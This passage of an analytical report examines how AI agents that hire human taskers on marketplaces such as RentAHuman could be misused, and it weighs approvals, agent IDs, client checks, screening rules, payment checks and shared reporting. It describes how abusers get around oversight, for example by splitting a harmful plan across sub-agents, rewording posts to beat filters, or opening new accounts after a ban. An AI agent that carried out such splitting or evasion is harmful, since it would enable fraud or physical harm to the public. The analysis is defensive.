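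Chan and colleagues warn that people could ignore flags that are too frequent or too complicated, much as internet users rarely read terms of service, and that people tend to trust automated systems without checking them enough. Suppose a shop's agent posts 40 errands a week and one errand a year is harmful. The shopkeeper would have to approve about 2,000 ordinary errands for each one she should stop, and she may well be clicking "yes" without reading when the harmful one appears.

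That worry is plausible, but it is not based on a measurement. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends testing whether supervisors notice a planted error, and how well they supervise when they are tired or watching several agents. A similar experiment on hiring would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could hide one suspicious errand among fifty ordinary ones and count how many people approve it.

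If agents asked their users only about certain jobs, such as those that send someone to a private home, they would interrupt less often but still cause delays. The woman in Leeds might have lost the car if her agent had waited for her to finish a meeting before hiring the tasker.

Approvals also leave a record, which makes it easier to assess who was responsible, as Chan and colleagues point out. If a tasker hurts someone, investigators could see whether the user had agreed to the job or never knew about it. Chan and colleagues also discuss tools for undoing what an agent has done, such as reversing a payment, but they accept that nobody can undo physical harm. Dangerous errands therefore have to be checked before the agent hires anyone.

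### Finding the person behind an agent

It helps to be able to identify a malicious user. Krook points out that agents without identifiers leave no traceable record, and compares the problem to prosecuting people who have no passport or photo ID.

Chan and colleagues suggest identity binding, which means confirming the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. Number plates and vehicle registers do much the same for cars. The name needn't be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when there is a legal reason to. People who deal with the agent might learn only that a real person is responsible for it.

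Chan and colleagues also propose agent IDs. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, with its own user, tools and history, and it can include other information, such as who is responsible for the agent. IDs could help with task splitting, where an agent creates sub-agents and gives each of them part of a harmful task. A marketplace that receives one job from each sub-agent has no particular reason to connect the jobs, but IDs could link all the sub-agents to the agent that created them. They present this as a way to respond to incidents, but a marketplace could also use it earlier, to compare an unusual job with previous ones from the same source before publishing it.

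Existing technology can partly identify AI agents. RentAHuman's server gives every account an identifier, but the identifier doesn't show who owns the account or what the same agent does on other sites. Login tokens have the same limitation, according to Chan and colleagues, and IP addresses can change or belong to several people at once.

Krook objects that a user whose agent loses its ID can create a new account with a new ID and commit the same crime again. This objection is strong if IDs are free and anonymous, but weaker if each new ID must be linked to the same verified person. He also discusses a gateway that would require an agent to identify itself and its owner before it could access a platform.

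A gateway works best if agents use a separate entrance, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. They think agent channels would make it easier to require IDs. RentAHuman's API and MCP connections are already agent channels. But some agents can hire people through a marketplace's ordinary website, where a rule for agents may not cover them. Chan and colleagues warned that it might be necessary to encourage agent channels before agents got good at using websites made for people.

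IDs have risks for honest users as well. Thieves could steal them, and a leak could show attackers which agents are worth targeting. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity online can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, so they don't think every use of an agent should require identity binding. The requirement seems easier to justify than most when an agent hires a stranger for a physical job, because the tasker gives up her own anonymity by turning up, and clients on RentAHuman often ask taskers for personal information.

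The larger difficulty is adoption. An ID is useful only to people and companies that recognise it, so the first marketplace to require one would put off some clients and gain little. The proposal is also still a design with open research questions, so there is no evidence yet of how much harmful hiring it would prevent.

### Checks on clients

A marketplace can check its clients without waiting for a universal ID. On its home page, RentAHuman tells clients to look at workers' verification before choosing one, or to let an AI agent choose. The page doesn't describe a similar way for workers to check clients.

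A badge isn't much help unless somebody has checked what it certifies. Mehta and Deshkumar found RentAHuman's "certified" badge on several problematic bounties. Built In reports that the site offers verified accounts for $9.99 a month, though it doesn't explain what the verification involves. If the badge comes with the subscription, it may show little more than that somebody paid. Chan and colleagues mention a worse example, the company TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, presumably because dishonest sites had more reason to want one.

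Older marketplaces at least have written rules against misuse. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids illegal, harmful and fraudulent uses, and holds people responsible for any automation tool they use on the site. The site also forbids clients to ask for workers' email addresses or phone numbers, or to generate referral traffic, which resembles one kind of abuse on RentAHuman. Such rules give the marketplace a clear reason to remove a job and give a doubtful worker a rule to cite, though people can still break them.

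RentAHuman seems to have been less strict at first. According to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*, the site's early task categories included "recon" (reconnaissance), alongside errands, pickups and photos. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign of moderation at the time. Bounties that openly asked for a hundred accounts with shared passwords stayed up as long as their clients wanted. Ordinary network security wouldn't have caught them, because the clients used valid keys and only the text of the bounty showed what they were doing.

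Mehta and Deshkumar also recommend limiting how fast one client can post. At one bounty an hour, the busiest MCP account would have needed 19 hours to post its 20 bounties. That would inconvenience someone farming accounts in bulk, but it would barely affect a plan that needs five errands over a month. A strict limit would also get in the way of honest businesses, such as a shop chain that wants photographs of all its branches on the same morning.

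### The seven screening rules

The best evidence on any of these defences comes from the simple rules that Mehta and Deshkumar tried on their 303 bounties. These rules search for certain words or check whether a number exceeds a limit.

| What the rule looks for | Bounties flagged | Abusive | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Shared passwords or logins | 4 | 4 | 0 |
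| Contact or payment outside the site | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Help with one-time passcodes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Secrecy or impersonation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Many workers at a low price | 35 | 34 | 1 |
| Following accounts on social media | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| At least one of the seven | 52 | 51 | 1 |

Some bounties broke several rules, so the rows add up to more than 52. Together, the rules flagged 17.2% of the bounties, with one false positive. This suggests that RentAHuman could have removed a lot of crude fraud with rules that a programmer could write in an afternoon.

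But the rules would probably do worse on new bounties. The researchers labelled 303 bounties, wrote the rules, and then tested the rules on the same 303. Every bounty that the coders had marked as abusive broke at least one rule, but this is much less surprising given that the researchers already knew which bounties the rules had to catch. They say that labelling first prevented circularity, but it only kept the rules from shaping the original labels.

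The rules also had some effect on the final labels. They flagged two bounties that one coder had considered borderline, and the researchers reviewed these again and decided they were abusive. Otherwise there would have been three false positives. The researchers also didn't count obvious tests and spam as false positives, because a marketplace would normally want to remove them.

Only 35 of the 51 abusive bounties appear in the six abuse classes, and the rule about many workers at a low price caught at least four of the missing ones. That rule caught 34 abusive bounties, but at most 30 of the 35 could have broken it, because the four identity-proxy bounties and the one about passcodes were each for a single worker. The missing bounties may well have been abusive, but the paper doesn't describe them well enough for a reader to judge. If some that the rule caught were just cheap bulk work,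 the rules wrongly flagged more bounties than the table shows.

The main problem with using these rules to prevent physical harm is that they target fraud. None of them checks for a named person, a home address or a request to watch a building. According to the paper, the rules caught every abusive bounty, which would include the one about finding a named person in San Francisco. They must have flagged it for some other feature, such as how the client wanted to be contacted. The rule that flagged the most bounties checks for clients who want many workers, but a client who wants somebody followed may need only one.

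Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that rewording would defeat simple rules like these. They suggest using the rules as a minimum and adding machine-learning classifiers that are harder to fool.

Even a good classifier would have trouble with rare and serious cases. Suppose a marketplace publishes 100,000 bounties a year, and ten of them are part of a violent plan. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one honest bounty in 250 would produce about 409 flags a year, or roughly eight a week. A small team could easily read that many, but they would have to recognise nine harmful errands among 400 innocent ones. If the client had split the plan well, the harmful errands might look exactly like the innocent ones. The reviewers would need more than the bounty's text, such as the client's identity, the client's other jobs, or a complaint from a worker.

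### Payment

The payment processor knows which account the money came from, how much was sent and when, but usually not what the job was for. Most jobs on RentAHuman pay little, so the amount is unlikely to attract attention.

The site's early payments were in stablecoins, according to The Decoder. These are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, normally one US dollar. The later use of cards and bank transfers probably makes clients easier to trace because, as Chan and colleagues note, banks already have to verify their customers under know-your-customer rules. A public record of cryptocurrency payments shows which accounts sent and received the money but not who owns them, so investigators usually have to get a name from a company that exchanged the coins for ordinary money, or from the marketplace itself.

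Checking the client only when the money leaves escrow may be too late for the victim, so the marketplace should verify the client when the money is deposited. It could also hold an unusual job for a few hours while someone reads it. Most honest clients could accept the delay, but those who need someone the same day might use another marketplace.

A verified name can point to the wrong person if an outsider has hijacked the client's agent. Payment checks can also exclude honest people. RentAHuman cited no particular law when it shut out the Iranian lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary. He argues that compliance software tends to block far more than sanctions require. For example, he says an Iranian student can't buy an ordinary AI subscription or join a chess website, although no regulation forbids it. The people who would benefit most from small jobs paid from abroad are often those whom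 banks and card companies refuse to serve. Shutting out workers like the lawyer does little to stop a malicious client, so a marketplace that wants to prevent harmful jobs should focus more on checking the people who order them.

### What taskers could know, and what they could do

The tasker is the last person who can stop the job, and sometimes the only one who sees the place where it happens. The marketplace could start by telling taskers who the client is, or at least how the job arrived. RentAHuman labelled nearly every client as human, although its server could distinguish the jobs that had come through the API or MCP. Mehta and Deshkumar want every bounty to show an accurate client label and the channel it came through. Showing the channel would take the site almost no effort. It is harder to establish whether an AI or a person with a short script posted the job, and the site would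 mostly have to rely on what clients declared.

Chan and colleagues note that there are already legal obligations to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and suggest that agent IDs could help with this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists informed consent to working for an agent as an open research question. Disclosure probably wouldn't deter many workers, since Evan Ratliff was open about his AI supervisors and still hired someone. Judging by the pay-cut experiment, it would probably have only a modest effect on harmful jobs too. Disclosing that the client is an AI also doesn't reveal the purpose of a task, such as how the photograph of the front door will be used.

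A stated purpose would help more with that. The marketplace could require every client to explain in a sentence why they want the job done, and show the answer to the tasker. A malicious client could lie, but the tasker could compare the lie with what she finds when she arrives, and investigators would have evidence that somebody deceived her. Knowing the purpose would also help taskers do ordinary jobs better, because they could tell which details matter, as the tasker in Glasgow did. Some honest clients would dislike the requirement, such as a company comparing its rivals' prices or a patient who doesn't want to explain why he needs a parcel from the pharmacy. The marketplace could let them give the reason only to its staff, but the tasker would then lose most of the benefit.

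Mehta and Deshkumar also suggest warnings on jobs that resemble known kinds of abuse. Like requests for approval, these warnings will work only if they are rare enough that people still read them.

A tasker who becomes suspicious needs somewhere to report it other than the police, who may not be interested in an odd van hire. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* tells people where to report a participant who breaks the rules. A useful system for physical jobs would also need to answer quickly, since the tasker may be standing outside the building. Even a small increase in reporting could matter, since in the earlier calculation a difference of a few percentage points was enough to change whether a plot with 20 taskers would probably stay secret.

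Taskers have a financial reason not to report a suspicious job. Someone who has already paid for a bus across town loses both the fare and the fee by walking away. Early on, RentAHuman's website mentioned no insurance or worker protection, according to Financial Express. Mehta and Deshkumar propose locking the escrow so that, once people have applied, a client can't close a job without paying or formally rejecting them. This would protect workers from clients who take free work, but it wouldn't compensate a tasker who walks away from a suspicious job.

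A marketplace could go further and pay a small fee to taskers who stop a job and explain why. Suppose it paid £10 for abandoning a £25 errand. An honest tasker with doubts would give up £15 rather than £25, and the £10 would probably cover her fare. Some people would invent doubts to collect the money, so the marketplace would have to limit how often anyone could claim. It could fund the fees from its share of each completed job. The idea is untested, and it would do least for people in serious financial trouble, for whom £15 may still be a lot.

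### Warning the public

Recruiters also find people outside marketplaces, for example through Telegram, where there may be no escrow, no labels and nobody reading the job posts. Governments can reach those people only by warning them directly.

Warning people that strangers online may be foreign agents would probably not be enough. Many of the Europeans who carried out sabotage for Russia knew they were committing a crime, and some of the Israelis who worked for Iran continued despite their suspicions. Describing how the work escalates might help more, because a person who has just earned €20 for an easy job can still quit without serious consequences. Promising lenient treatment to anyone who reports early might persuade people who have gone further to come forward, though it could also let some willing offenders escape punishment.

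It would be hard to tell whether such a campaign had worked. More calls to a hotline could mean that people were more alert or that recruiters were more active. Arrests and foiled plots are also ambiguous, since a rise like the one in Israel can reflect better detection as well as more recruitment. A government could get a clearer answer by running the campaign in some regions before others and comparing how many people in each report being approached. A simpler test would be to send people a fake job offer and see how many report it, but deceiving the public would raise ethical objections.

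### Putting the reports together

Each of these checks shows someone only part of what happened. The developer may have the conversation but not know whether anyone turned up. The marketplace has the jobs it published, the payment company has the transfers, and the tasker has seen the location. A guard at the site may have noticed a stranger taking pictures.

Combining these views can turn weak evidence into something worth investigating. In the earlier example of the van hire, one odd detail left the chance that the client was an attacker at only about one in ten thousand. If a second tasker reports an equally telling detail about another job for the same client, the chance rises to about one in a hundred, and a third such report raises it to about one in two.

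This calculation assumes that the three details are independent, which they often won't be. A film company or an eccentric artist could easily give three people three strange errands, so the real increase would be smaller. Still, the calculation shows how reports that would rightly be ignored on their own might together justify a phone call to the client. Somebody has to notice that the reports concern the same client, which at present is likely only if all three taskers complain to the same marketplace.

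According to Chan and colleagues, a shared reporting system would need tools that let people and agents collect information and file reports, and its operators would need ways to pick out the informative reports and respond to large numbers of them. Including an agent's ID in each report would let operators match reports from different places. No developer monitors agents that run on a user's own computer, but the people who deal with those agents could report them to such a system.

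Existing systems fall well short of this. Some AI companies pay people who find flaws in their products, and several civil society groups collect reports of AI incidents. But Chan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nothing commits governments or companies to respond to those incidents. Companies also have a reason not to report incidents, because doing so can associate them with a dangerous product. Confidential reporting, which already exists in aviation, could make them more willing to share what went wrong. Chan and colleagues think holding anyone accountable would probably still require government intervention.

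AI also makes it easier to write convincing false reports. An attacker could send thousands of them to distract the authorities from a real one, or use them to get an innocent competitor banned. Requiring each report to come from a verified person would help, but it might deter a frightened tasker who wants to stay anonymous. As a compromise, the marketplace could withhold the tasker's name but confirm that the report came from someone who took the job.

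Companies could also tell each other about clients they have banned. The attacker in British Columbia got around OpenAI's ban with a second account, and a ban by one company does even less to stop someone from going to another. But if every marketplace copies the others' bans, one mistake could shut an honest person out of all of them, much as a blanket rule about nationality shut out the lawyer in Iran. People on a shared list would need to be able to find out why they were listed and to appeal.

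Internet providers can already give information about their customers to criminal investigations, and Chan and colleagues use this as a model for whoever holds the identities behind agents. If three taskers reported the same client, the police could ask for the legal name behind that client. This would work without giving marketplaces the legal name behind every agent or sending the police a report of every odd errand.
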